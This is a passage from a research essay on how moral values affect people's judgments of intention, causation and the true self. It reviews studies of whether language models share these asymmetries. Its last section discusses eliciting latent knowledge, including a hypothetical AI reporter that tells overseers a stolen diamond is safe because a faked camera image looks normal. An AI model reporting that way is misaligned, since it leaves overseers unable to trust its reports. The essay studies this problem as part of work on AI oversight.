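| Sensible but irrelevant | 0.63 | 0.09 | 1.08 | 0.40 |
| Silly | 0.45 | −0.04 | 0.89 | 0.13 |

The side-by-side figures are only roughly comparable with the others, because they depend on how much the difference between the two ratings varied from person to person. But when people can see that the cap or the knot is the only difference between two stories, most stop treating it as relevant to what Mark caused. This is good evidence of a mistake because it relies on people's own standards rather than a philosopher's theory of causation.

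People who see both stories may instead give matching answers just to look consistent. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same pressure applied in the smoking ban case, where most people still gave different answers. The two groups in the original design may also have used the rating scale differently, as happened when one group rated the number −2 as larger than another group rated the number 2. If so, the first experiment would overstate how much people's beliefs differed.

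Another possibility is that people think rule-breakers are careless, and that a careless person should have foreseen the accident. Güver and Kneer tested this with another 1,640 people, using the rubbish story and a new one set at a shooting range, where a wild boar frightens a hiker, who tumbles down a hill into the path of Mark's bullet. Some participants judged whether Mark could have foreseen injuries before they learned that there had been any. Whether he had broken an irrelevant or silly rule made no detectable difference to these judgments. But when the same people read about the accident, they rated Mark as more of a cause if he had broken one of those rules.

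Participants who already knew about the accident judged it more foreseeable if he had broken an irrelevant or silly rule. Güver and Kneer attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. This is plausible, but their direct tests of whether hindsight increased the effect of the rules were not statistically significant in either story.

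Some of the seemingly irrelevant rules may also be relevant. The shooting range requires people to wear protective gloves and glasses, and Mark wears neither. He could have obeyed the rule by putting them on or by not shooting, and if he hadn't shot, the bullet would not have hit anyone. If people imagine him not shooting, the counterfactual theory predicts a higher rating. This reply doesn't work for the green cap, because the powder would have burned no matter what he had on his head. Güver and Kneer acknowledge that they never asked participants what they thought would have happened without the violation, so they regard their evidence against the counterfactual theory as preliminary.

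Güver and Kneer are also cautious about relevant rules. About two-thirds of people who compared the festival with a smoking ban to the festival without one rated Mark differently in the two cases. Güver and Kneer suggest that a defender of the bias account could compare this to framing effects. People make different choices depending on whether a question describes the same outcome as lives saved or lives lost, and many continue to do so after someone points out the inconsistency. Some biases probably do persist in this way. But if an effect that disappears on reflection counts as a bias, and one that survives counts as a persistent bias, then no result of reflection could support a competence account.

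These results matter in court because British and American judges have often said that "cause" has its ordinary meaning in law. But the law treats a violation as irrelevant if it is not suitably related to the harm. In *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough* (1899), a tree fell on a speeding tram. The tram would not have been under the tree when it fell if it had been going more slowly, but the court held that its speed did not cause the accident. If jurors reason like the participants who read only one story, they may not always disregard such violations.

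### "Caused" and "is accountable for"

Fred Adams and Annie Steadman offered a pragmatic explanation of the chairman results soon after Knobe published them. Saying that someone didn't do something intentionally is a common way to excuse him. Participants who think the chairman deserves blame may therefore avoid saying this about him, even if they don't believe he intended the harm. The help version creates no such conflict, because saying that he didn't help intentionally suggests, correctly, that he deserves no credit. Adams and Steadman accept that people use "intentionally" this way but deny that it reveals people's concept of intentional action.

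In *How prescriptive norms influence causal inferences*, Samland and Waldmann (2016) argue that something similar happens with "cause", except that people take the question in a different sense. They think "Did she cause it?" can be about either someone's causal contribution or her moral accountability. For example, a parent who asks "Who caused this mess?" usually wants to know who should answer for it, not which events preceded it. People who say that the professor caused the problem may likewise only mean that he is accountable for it.

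In five experiments, Samland and Waldmann compared the hypothesis that people are judging accountability with Alicke's model and the counterfactual theory. If the hypothesis is right, people's answers should depend on possible excuses, such as whether the agent knew about the rule, as well as on whether the behaviour was abnormal. Samland and Waldmann report that the results favoured their own account.

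An earlier paper by the same psychologists, *Highlighting the Causal Meaning of Causal Test Questions*, tried to remove the ambiguity by directing attention to how the cause worked. Norms no longer influenced causal judgments when participants learned about the causes by observing one case after another, which agrees with Danks and colleagues' findings on observational learning.

The evidence about excuses is less decisive than it first appears. Lara Kirfel and Jonathan Phillips also found that people do not judge someone who unknowingly breaks a rule to be more of a cause than someone who obeys it. But they explain this with the counterfactual theory: an ignorant violation seems less abnormal, so it gives people less reason to imagine an alternative. The bias account predicts the same result, because people have less desire to blame someone who did not know about the rule.

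Güver and Kneer object that participants who saw both festival stories rated the two men under a single question, with one scale directly below the other. They doubt that people would read "caused" in two different ways on adjacent lines. This objection seems mistaken, because people could read both lines as asking about accountability. A man who smokes where smoking is forbidden is plausibly more accountable for a fire than one who smokes where it is allowed. The same reading explains why the caps made no difference once people could compare the stories.

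More seriously, accountability cannot explain the results about the wires or the drop in Billy's rating, and neither can blame. Samland and Waldmann may be right about many stories in which a person does something wrong, but their account doesn't cover all norm effects.

### An attempt to cancel the side-effect effect

If people call the harm intentional only to avoid excusing the chairman, they should stop calling it intentional when they can condemn him another way. Philosophers call this "cancelling" the effect. Knobe's original experiment and the German survey had already weakly tested this prediction by asking about blame first, and most people still called the harm intentional.

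In 2021 Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood argued that earlier tests had not let people condemn the chairman strongly enough. They gave some participants the harm version and asked them to rate a long statement saying that the chairman didn't intentionally harm the environment, but that he harmed it knowingly, is morally responsible for it and should be blamed. Other participants read the harm or the help version and rated a simple statement that he didn't intentionally harm, or help, the environment.

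The simple statements produced the usual asymmetry. But people who read the harm version agreed with the long statement about as much as people who read the help version agreed that the chairman didn't help intentionally. Lindauer and Southwood concluded that the asymmetry disappears when people have another way to express their condemnation.

The long statement makes several claims at once, so people may accept it because they agree about the blame, even if they disagree about the intention. Critics tested this in 2022 with three experiments that used only the harm version. In the first, 67 people ranked four statements, one for each combination of whether the harm was intentional and whether the chairman was to blame for knowingly causing it. About half (52%) gave the top rank to the statement that he harmed the environment intentionally and was to blame. Only 21% gave it to the statement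 that blamed him but denied that the harm was intentional. Both statements condemn him, so a wish to condemn does not explain the preference.

In another experiment, 54 people rated the statement that the chairman knowingly harmed the environment and should be blamed. They then rated the statement that he harmed it intentionally. On average they agreed with both, and nobody accepted the first while rejecting the second.

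The remaining experiment compared 50 people who rated all four combinations with 200 who each rated one. On the pragmatic account, people should have been less willing to say that the harm was intentional when they could see other ways to condemn the chairman. Their ratings hardly changed. But people also tended to agree with Lindauer and Southwood's statement, even when it appeared next to its apparent opposite. Half of those who rated all four agreed that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and was to blame, and also agreed that he did not harm it intentionally but was to blame.

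These experiments have limitations too. Nobody read the help version, so the results do not show whether the gap between harm and help stayed the same size. The participants had all responded to an advertisement for a free personality test. Still, the results undermine Lindauer and Southwood's conclusion, because someone who agrees with the long statement may well think the chairman harmed the environment intentionally.

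It is less clear why so many people accepted both statements. They may have understood "not intentionally, but knowingly" to mean that "intentionally" was too weak, as someone might say that a cook didn't make dinner but produced a feast. The wording does not fit this reading well, because the "he" in "but *he* knowingly harmed" makes the first half sound like a real denial.

A more promising explanation is that "intentionally" has two senses. The narrow sense covers only what someone is trying to do, as an end or a means, while the wider sense also covers what they do knowingly. The contrast between "intentionally" and "knowingly" in Lindauer and Southwood's statement may lead people to think of the narrow sense. The two-sense explanation fits a study by Shaun Nichols and Joseph Ulatowski, who asked people to explain their answers about the chairman. Those who called the effect intentional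 tended to mention that he knew about it, while those who denied it was intentional tended to mention his motives.

If "intentionally" has two senses, people who disagree about whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally can both be right. But having two senses does not explain the side-effect effect, because the chairman knew about the benefit as well as the harm. If the wider sense requires only knowledge, he also helped the environment intentionally in that sense. We would still need to explain why people use the wider sense for harm and the narrower one for help, and the most obvious explanation is that they think the harm is bad. If the wider sense also requires blameworthiness, then evaluation is part of its meaning, which fits a competence account.

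### Values as part of understanding

Knobe made the general case for a competence account in *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist* (2010). Many psychologists had assumed that people understand one another much as a scientist would, and that moral reactions sometimes interfere. Knobe argued that moral considerations are instead part of how ordinary understanding works. A separate error or conversational effect might explain morality's influence on any one concept, but he thought the many similar effects more plausibly had a common source.

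If Alicke is right, a single wish to blame could make people exaggerate what someone knew, intended and caused, so the number of affected judgments is not strong evidence for Knobe's view by itself. Knobe also needs to explain why a properly working mind would use moral considerations in this way. He proposes that people understand what happened partly by comparing it with other possibilities. They cannot consider every possibility, and their moral views help determine which ones they use. They compare the chairman's indifference with the attitude he ought to have had, and they compare the professor's taking a pen with leaving the pens alone.

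Jonathan Phillips, Jamie Luguri and Knobe tested this proposal in 2015. They studied judgments about intention, cause, freedom, and whether someone did something or allowed it to happen. For example, people tend to say that a ship's captain in a storm was forced to throw his cargo overboard, but not that he was forced to throw his wife overboard. The researchers argue that people judge this way because keeping his wife on board seems like an alternative he should have taken seriously, even if the ship would then have sunk.

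For each of the four concepts, the researchers found that moral judgments affected how relevant people thought an agent's alternatives were. These ratings statistically mediated the effect of morality on the original judgment. The researchers also manipulated the relevance of the alternatives directly, which changed people's answers about all four concepts. The manipulation is much better evidence than the mediation analysis that the way people think about alternatives affects these judgments.

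Phillips and colleagues' account, in which moral judgments affect which alternatives people consider, does not show that people are using the concepts correctly, because a bias could work the same way. A juror who dislikes a defendant may keep imagining how he might have behaved better, and so exaggerate what he caused. To defend a competence account, one also has to argue that people's moral views are a good guide to which alternatives matter. Hitchcock and Knobe make an argument of this kind for causation, based on how causal judgments help people find the best thing to change.

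Sytsma defends a different competence account of causation. He thinks saying that Mark caused the injuries is, in ordinary English, close to saying that Mark was responsible for them. Samland and Waldmann treat this as one of two ways to read the question, but Sytsma thinks it is what people ordinarily mean. Some lawyers have held a similar view of "proximate cause", the kind of cause that can make someone legally liable. William Prosser and Page Keeton thought "responsible cause" would be a better name.

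Güver and Kneer regard the silly rules as a serious problem for Sytsma, because refusing to wear a green cap does not make Mark more responsible for the fire. If people apply a concept of responsibility correctly, the cap should not affect their answers. Güver and Kneer reject the reply that anything that affects people's judgments of responsibility may legitimately affect their causal judgments too. They consider it too permissive, since it would justify even a sexist judgment about what a woman caused.

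But Sytsma can accept that such judgments are mistaken. People can have a concept that involves responsibility and still make mistakes about who is responsible, just as they can understand the word "unfair" and misjudge what is fair. On this view, someone who says that Mark caused more of the harm because of his cap is wrong about Mark's responsibility, and therefore wrong about how much of it he caused. The experiments with silly rules are good evidence that people make mistakes, but they don't show whether the concept people are misapplying is purely descriptive.

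### What is left without the values

Questions about intention, cause and the true self differ in how much of them someone could answer without making a value judgment, so the choice between error, ambiguity and ordinary meaning may not come out the same for all three.

Most of the factual content of causal questions is easy to separate from moral judgment. Facts alone determine whether the fire would have happened if Mark had not been smoking, or how many people it takes to set off a motion detector. It is much less obvious that they also determine which of several necessary factors deserves to be called *the* cause, and people still distinguish between relevant violations and permitted acts when they see both together. The best explanation therefore seems to be a mixture of ordinary meaning and error. Singling out the man who ignored a smoking ban can be a reasonable use of the concept,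 but singling out the man without a green cap is a mistake.

Intention is harder to separate from evaluation. In principle, one can say what the chairman foresaw, wanted and was trying to do without making a moral judgment, but people's answers to some of these questions also vary with the outcome. For example, they agree more strongly that he knew about the harm than that he knew about the benefit. People who agreed on all the answers might still disagree about whether he harmed the environment intentionally.

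The evidence counts against the idea that people call the harm intentional only to express blame. It is harder to tell whether "intentional" expresses a single concept with a threshold that depends on values, or has two senses, with values influencing which one people use. Researchers could make progress by defining the two senses for people and asking about each in both versions of the case. If the asymmetry disappeared, that would favour the ambiguity account. If it remained even when people were asked only what the chairman was trying to achieve, bias would become a more likely explanation.

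Mark's case suggests that there may be no factual question left to answer about the true self. The argument's first premise is plausible here, because liberals and conservatives read the same description of him. But the second premise requires a fact that settles which group is right, and such a fact is hard to find.

People may therefore be making a value judgment in language that sounds descriptive, which would not be a mistake. Or they may believe that everyone has a hidden essence that makes one answer correct. If no such essence exists, liberals and conservatives are both wrong about Mark, and they would still be wrong if their values did not influence their answers.

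## Whether language models show the same asymmetries

Language models learn mostly from human writing, so values may affect their answers about intention, cause and the true self in the same way they affect people's. Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. In finetuning, it learns to respond to questions and instructions, often from example answers and people's ratings of its output. Researchers have tested whether models show the asymmetries when judging intention and cause, mostly using models released before 2025.

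### The chairman story again

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, gave the chairman story to four models from that year and collected about 100 responses from each. OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 always answered that the chairman intentionally harmed the environment in one version of the story but did not intentionally help it in the other. Meta's Llama 2 Chat 70b showed the same asymmetry less consistently.

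People are more divided than the models, even in the German survey. Almeida and colleagues link the models' uniformity to an earlier finding that GPT-3 answered some debatable questions almost as consistently as people answer 2 + 2.

The models may simply have learned the usual answer to the chairman story rather than a general way of judging side effects. The story had been in print for twenty years, usually next to the percentages of people who gave each answer. Less famous stories therefore make a better test.

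### Before and after finetuning

In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) used 80 stories from earlier psychological research, half with a bad side effect and half with a good one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether he intentionally caused their deaths. The researchers ran every story 283 times on each model, slightly varying a setting that controls the output's randomness. These runs are repeated samples from the same model, so they give little evidence of how it would respond to other stories.

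The companies that make the Llama, Mistral and Gemma models publish both the pretrained and the finetuned versions, so the researchers could compare them. The number in each name is roughly how many billions of adjustable values the model has.

| Model | Pretrained: bad / good side effect | Gap | Finetuned: bad / good side effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.63 / 3.68 | −0.05 | 6.97 / 5.27 | 1.70 |
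| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.59 / 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 / 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.61 / 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 / 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.56 / 3.65 | −0.09 | 7.76 / 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.76 / 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 / 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 4.83 / 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83 / 3.76 | 6.07 |

For comparison, 22 people in an earlier study rated 20 of the same stories. Their ratings averaged 7.62 for bad side effects and 4.47 for good ones, a gap of 3.15. Only the two larger Gemma models had a wider gap after finetuning, though the human figure is imprecise because it comes from only 22 people. Unlike the people, four of the six finetuned models also rated good side effects above the midpoint. In those four, finetuning raised the ratings for both kinds of side effect, but more for bad ones.

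Raimondi and colleagues suggest that the effect grows with model size. The effect is larger in the larger Gemma models, but it is almost the same in the two Llama models.

They conclude that models learn the asymmetry during finetuning. This would be surprising, because pretraining documents presumably contain many human judgments that show it. Their explanation is that predicting text doesn't require a model to judge consistently, whereas finetuning encourages consistent answers and so amplifies a latent asymmetry. But if the asymmetry was already latent, finetuning did more to reveal it than to teach it.

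The pretrained ratings can't settle this, because a pretrained model has had little training in answering questions. When a prompt ends with "Answer:", the model may produce a number that has little to do with the story. Such numbers would average near the middle of the scale for both kinds of side effect, as the pretrained ratings do.

Suppose pretrained Gemma-2-9B had the full gap of 3.83 when its answer depended on the story, but this happened only 13% of the time and it otherwise produced an unrelated number. Its average gap would be 0.13 × 3.83, or about 0.50, close to the observed 0.51. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a model without the asymmetry from one that has it but rarely answers the question.

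As a simple control, researchers could ask the pretrained models about plain cases in the same format, such as whether Bill intentionally released the gadget, or whether someone who tripped intentionally broke a vase. High ratings for the first and low ratings for the second would show that the models can use the scale, so their nearly equal ratings for good and bad side effects would be informative. If the ratings for the plain cases were also near the middle, we could conclude nothing about morality from the original result. Researchers could also put a few worked answers to unrelated questions before each story, which often gets a pretrained model to follow a format.

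### Patching a layer

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have 32, and Gemma-2-9B has 42. For each piece of the text, a layer takes in a long list of numbers, called activations, adds its own results and passes the list on.

Raimondi and colleagues compared the average activations for good and bad side effects. They found little difference in the pretrained models but clear differences in the middle and later layers of the finetuned ones. However, they measured activations at the last position in the prompt, just before the model produces its rating. If a model is about to give a 10 to one story and a 6 to another, its activations there must differ, whatever the reason for the ratings.

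To test whether particular layers cause the asymmetry, they used a method called layer patching:

1. Run a story through the pretrained model and record the activations after one layer, for example layer 15.
2. Give the same story to the finetuned model, but replace its activations after layer 15 with the recorded ones.
3. Let the finetuned model's remaining layers finish the calculation and produce a rating.
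4. Do this for all 80 stories, and subtract the average rating for good side effects from the average for bad ones.
5. Repeat the procedure for every other layer.

Replacing the activations at the most effective layer (patching) reduced the gap from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral-7B, and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma-2-9B. The researchers conclude that patching a single critical layer is enough to eliminate the effect.

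The phrase "a single layer" is misleading, though, because each layer builds on the results of all the layers before it. Replacing the activations after layer 15 therefore discards everything the finetuned model computed in its first fifteen layers. The result combines the pretrained model's lower layers with the finetuned model's upper layers, so the asymmetry could depend on finetuning in any of the lower layers.

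Patching may also have damaged the model's ability to give ratings at all. The upper layers receive activations from a model they were not finetuned with, and may no longer connect the rating to the story. A model that gave every story a 5 would have a gap of zero. The patched gaps in Llama and Gemma are smaller than those of the pretrained models that supplied the activations (0.24 and 0.51), which is suspicious because patching should have reproduced those gaps if it had simply restored the pretrained models' judgments. One reason may be that the researchers report the lowest gap from any layer, which will tend to be low partly by chance. They don't report the two averages behind each patched gap, which would show whether ratings for harm fell, ratings for help rose, or the model gave everything the same number.

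The researchers tested the patched models on four standard benchmarks, and average accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points. But these benchmarks can't show that the abilities produced by finetuning survived, because the pretrained models, which have had no finetuning, score only 0.1 to 2.2 points below the patched ones.

The averages also obscure a larger drop on one benchmark. Patched Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell from 56% to 46%, while its scores on two other benchmarks rose.

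The control for the pretrained models would help here too. If a patched model still gave high ratings to deliberate acts and low ratings to accidents, but no longer rated harm above help, patching would have removed something specific to side effects. If its ratings for deliberate acts and accidents also converged, patching would only have made it worse at rating. Researchers could also patch the finetuned model's activations into the pretrained one to see whether the asymmetry appears.

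### Rule-breakers as causes

Almeida and colleagues also gave their four models the stories about rule-breaking and causal structure, including the one in which Billy and Suzy set off a motion detector. When the outcome needed both people, all four models gave the rule-breaker a higher causal rating, as people do, although Claude 2.1's increase was small enough to be due to chance.

When either person's action is enough to cause the outcome, people give the rule-breaker a lower causal rating. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro gave the rule-breaker a higher rating, by 1.2 and 0.7 standard deviations, while Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 gave a lower one. Neither decrease was reliable by itself, but in both models the effect of breaking a rule differed significantly between the two causal structures.

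GPT-4 and Gemini Pro answered as one would expect if they associated wrongdoing with the word "caused" regardless of the structure of the case. Almeida and colleagues also suggest that these models may simply have been less sensitive to causal structure.

Overall agreement with people can hide such differences. Across the sixteen versions of the stories, GPT-4's average ratings correlated best with people's (0.68), even though it gave the rule-breaker a higher rating in both structures. Claude 2.1's ratings changed in the same directions as people's, but the correlation between them was about zero.

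Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, tested models on a wider range of stories. They took 144 stories about causes and 62 moral dilemmas from 24 cognitive science papers, and collected yes-or-no answers from 25 people for each. They classified the human answers to each story as "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" (a split no wider than 60 to 40), and checked whether models gave the same result. On the causal stories, GPT-4 did better than the other models but agreed with people on only 43% of them. Guessing would give about a third.

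The researchers then estimated how much each feature of a story changed the chance of a "yes". People were about 25 percentage points more likely to name an event as a cause when it was abnormal. The effect was stronger in text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 series, and absent in three small models.

Models also differed in which kind of norm affected their causal judgments more. People were more likely to name an event as a cause if it violated a prescriptive norm than if it violated a statistical one. GPT-4 and an early version of Claude showed a similar pattern, but text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT showed the opposite. In the moral dilemmas, people found harm more permissible as a side effect than as a means, but no model clearly favored either.

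These estimates average over stories that differ in several ways, so they are less reliable than comparisons of two matched versions. Some of the models' disagreements with people also came from misreading the stories. Nie and colleagues examined ten causal stories that each of four models had got wrong, and found that one of the small models had misstated the facts in eight of them. GPT-4 had misstated them in none, so at least some of its disagreements with people were about how to classify those facts.

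### Predicting what people would say

Many later tests ask models to predict human answers. BIG-Bench Hard, a widely used set of difficult tasks, includes 187 questions from experiments on causation and intention. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reproduces one of them, the story of the black and red wires, which asks how "a typical person" would answer. A model could answer this question correctly by predicting that people will blame the misplaced red wire, even if it would treat the two wires alike when asked directly what caused the short circuit.

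In *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025) report that six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched the majority's answer on 73% to 85% of the questions about intention but only 55% to 67% of those about causation. The intention scores are less precise because they are based on only 46 questions. The average person scored about 70% on the whole set. It is hard for anyone to score much higher consistently, because the answer key treats a 51–49 split among participants as if everyone had agreed.

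Zhang and colleagues also built a larger test of 1,093 causal questions, mostly by having GPT-4o rewrite existing stories. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which are trained to work through problems at length before answering, scored 57% and 55%. Seven models without this kind of training scored between 59% and 65%. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 54%.

Models improved when the researchers had them work out whether each event broke a norm, was intended, and was necessary or sufficient for the outcome, then apply fixed rules to the results. DeepSeek-R1's score on the rewritten stories rose to 70%, but this gain is partly circular because the researchers had used the same rules to check the answers to those stories. On the original causal questions, whose answers come from human experiments, GPT-4's score rose from 62% to 75%. Models may therefore be able to identify the norms in a story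 without giving them the weight that people do.

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) draws on the MoCa stories and asks models to predict whether most people would say yes, most would say no, or opinion would be about evenly split. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 45% of the time (guessing would give 33%), compared with 71% on separate questions about whether an event was necessary or sufficient for an outcome (guessing would give 50%).

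In one story, a student called Granger refuses to join his classmates in cheating on a test and earns the last available A. The next student down gets a B and narrowly misses the grades she needs for medical school. Most people said that Granger did not cause this, but Gemini predicted that they would say he did.

The model missed 44 of the 45 evenly split questions, which may reflect a real weakness. But the answer key is unreliable for such questions, because with only 25 people per story, a 15–10 split could easily come from a population that is evenly divided or one that is 70% in favour.

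### How hard someone tried

Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, in *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (2025), tested whether models consider what people could have done differently. In their scenarios, two contestants try to lift a box together. The force each exerts is their strength multiplied by their effort, so a contestant with a strength of 5 who makes a 60% effort exerts a force of 3. The researchers described 55 attempts to GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4, asked how much credit or blame each contestant deserved, and compared the answers with those of people who had seen the attempts as pictures.

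The models' answers mostly followed the force each contestant exerted. When two contestants made the same effort, the models favoured the stronger one, who had exerted more force, while people gave both similar credit or blame. When two contestants exerted the same force, the models treated them alike, but people gave more credit to the weaker one for trying harder. A formula that combined actual effort with how easily more or less effort could have changed the result fitted people's answers best.

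GPT-4's ratings for successful attempts still correlated at 0.90 with people's, because trying harder usually means exerting more force. Nobody in these stories breaks a rule, so the experiment doesn't test for norm effects. But the leading explanation of those effects is that people imagine what could have happened instead, and these models seem to have given such alternatives little weight. If so, when GPT-4 rates a rule-breaker as more of a cause, it may do so for a different reason than people do.

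Models don't pick up every human tendency. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) asked more than 20 models about an effect with two independent causes and compared their answers with those of 48 students. People often treat one cause as evidence for the other, even when they aren't told whether the effect occurred. And when the effect has occurred and one cause is present, they don't sufficiently lower their estimate of how likely the other cause is. Most of the models made neither mistake. Researchers therefore can't assume that models show a side-effect effect without testing for it, though the study isn't evidence against one, because its stories did not vary norms or moral value.

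### Newer models and the true self

No published test of the side-effect effect appears to cover a model released in 2026. The most recent results are for Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral-7B, which are small by current standards and were all released by the end of 2024. Benchmarks of causal judgment include models from early 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, but they measure overall agreement with people. Researchers seem to have compared matched stories with and without a broken rule only for the models that Almeida and colleagues tested in 2023.

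Nobody seems to have tested whether language models see people's true selves as good. Some papers with similar titles are about how models represent themselves. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models tended to favour the name of whichever model they identified as. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) examines whether a model's "I" refers to its weights, model family, goal or something else.

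Mark's story would make a good test because a model cannot match both liberals and conservatives, who disagree about whether his beliefs belong to his true self. Researchers could see which group's answers a model gives by default, and whether the answers change when they ask it to respond as a liberal or a conservative. Nie and colleagues tried something similar by giving two GPT-3.5 models 25 invented personas. Agreement with people varied more by persona on the moral dilemmas (19% to 37%) than on the causal stories (37% to 43%).

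## What an AI reporter would inherit from human answers

Researchers have mostly tested whether language models answer as people do, but for some purposes that is the wrong goal. An AI system may work out things that nobody watching it can see, and its users would want to know those things rather than what they would have guessed themselves. People still have to teach the system to answer in human language, largely through their own answers. If those answers contain value judgments, the system may learn the judgments along with the language.

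### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem using an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part, the predictor, takes in what a camera shows and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to good-looking ones.

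Some of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look fine, so people would approve the plan. But the predictor could have predicted the video correctly only if its calculations somehow represented the picture and the theft. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the system to report such facts.

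An obvious approach is to add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train it on simple cases, where people are sure what happened, and hope it also answers correctly in complicated ones.

Unfortunately, two very different reporters could do equally well in training. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human concepts. For example, if the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator would find the diamond among those points and report that it is in the thief's bag. A human simulator uses only the predicted video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that. The two agree whenever people judge correctly, but when a picture hides the theft, the human simulator reports that the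 diamond is safe.

Nobody has found a training method that reliably produces the direct translator. The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals in a contest for solutions, and its *ELK prize results* describes counterexamples to all the main approaches.

Christiano has also expressed the difference in symbols. Let *q* be a question and *ω* the observations, such as a video. The person and the AI each have a model of the world, and each uses it to form beliefs from *ω*. A function *c* converts the AI's beliefs into the terms of the human model. Another function, *Answer*, takes a question and some beliefs in human terms, and gives a reply in ordinary language. Then:

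- Intended answer = *Answer*(*q*, *c*(what the AI believes given *ω*))
- Human answer = *Answer*(*q*, what a person believes given *ω*)

The direct translator gives the intended answer, and the human simulator gives the human answer. They differ in whose beliefs they use, but they share the function *Answer*.

### Questions that seem unambiguous

Christiano and colleagues chose the diamond partly because facts of this kind are not "philosophically fraught", unlike claims about what an AI is trying to do or whether it is lying. In their outline of the training procedure, the questioner is supposed to choose questions that people think have an unambiguous answer.

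In an appendix on "narrow" elicitation, Christiano and colleagues explain that the reporter only has to answer questions that people already understand, and only when the right answer would be clear to someone who knew what was going on. It doesn't have to say whether an object that an AI has built atom by atom counts as a strawberry, or detect subtle manipulation, such as an advertisement that slowly changes what someone wants. They think narrow answers may be enough for safety, because people who stay alive and free to think can settle the harder questions later.

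The restriction removes much of the problem. Whether the diamond is on the pedestal doesn't depend on anyone's approval, and the experiments on intention, cause and the true self give no reason to think that people's values affect their answers to such questions. But a question can also seem unambiguous to people because their values have settled it. Nine in ten Germans said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, so whether he did would look like a good training question.

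People may not notice this influence. Someone who reads only one version of a story has no reason to consider that a good outcome might have changed their answer. The people who held the missing green cap against the smoker presumably didn't realise it.

*Disgust sensitivity predicts intuitive disapproval of gays* (Inbar, Pizarro and colleagues, 2009) used the side-effect effect to detect disapproval that people might not express openly. Participants read about someone whose behaviour had the side effect of encouraging gay men to kiss in public. The researchers did not expect the students they studied to call this wrong. But the more easily disgusted participants were, the more likely they were to say that the person had encouraged the kissing intentionally. The researchers chose this measure partly because people don't usually think of a judgment about intention as a way of condemning someone.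 A reporter trained on labels like these could learn a prejudice that the people who supplied them would disown.

Arbital's *Value-laden*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes categories that people apply using their views about what ought to be, "whether or not they notice". Its examples include "poison". Two people can agree about everything vodka does to the body but disagree about whether it is poisonous. Asking people to choose only questions with clear answers would not exclude such categories, because each person may find their own answer clear.

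### Asking why the picture looks normal

Questions about causes are harder to exclude than questions about intention, because narrow elicitation relies on them. Christiano and colleagues want to know why a video shows healthy, happy people. The normal explanation is that the people are living ordinary lives in front of a working camera, but the camera might be pointing at a film, or the people might be actors. The reporter doesn't have to describe the alternative in detail, as long as it doesn't give the normal explanation when that explanation is false.

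In one of their examples, a chair looks the same as it did a minute ago. If someone has secretly swapped it for an identical one, it would be wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. Values don't matter much here, because whether someone swapped the chair doesn't depend on whether they were allowed to.

Moral judgments could matter when an outcome has several causes. Suppose a technician has permission to replace a vault's live video with a recording for ten minutes every night while servicing the camera. One night, a thief takes the diamond during those ten minutes. The owner asks why the screen showed a diamond that was no longer there. The false image depended on both the recording and the theft, but people would tend to name the thief, because the thief broke a rule and the technician didn't. An AI reporter that had learned to select causes as people do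 might not mention the recording, even though the owner could easily stop the nightly replacement.

The owner could avoid this by asking separately whether the video was live, whether anyone had entered the vault, and so on. But the owner would have to know what to ask, and people want a reporter largely because they may not know what could have gone wrong.

### Where the values enter

Christiano and colleagues don't discuss the side-effect effect, and no published work seems to examine what it would mean for a reporter, so the consequences have to be inferred by combining the two lines of research. In Christiano's notation, values could affect a human answer in three places.

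Moral judgments could affect what the person answering believes. Some of Alicke's students may have assumed that a man hiding cocaine was also a bad driver. A human simulator would copy this assumption, but a direct translator would not, because it answers from the AI's beliefs about how the man drove.

Values could also affect the human concept, and therefore the conversion *c*. Suppose a person's model of the world represents whether the chairman acted intentionally, just as it represents where the diamond is. The AI's own model might represent everything the chairman foresaw and wanted but contain nothing that corresponds to "intentionally". To fill in this part of the person's model as the person would, *c* may have to take into account how the chairman ought to have felt about the environment.

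Or the person's model might contain only what the chairman foresaw and wanted, and values might enter through *Answer* by affecting the choice of words.

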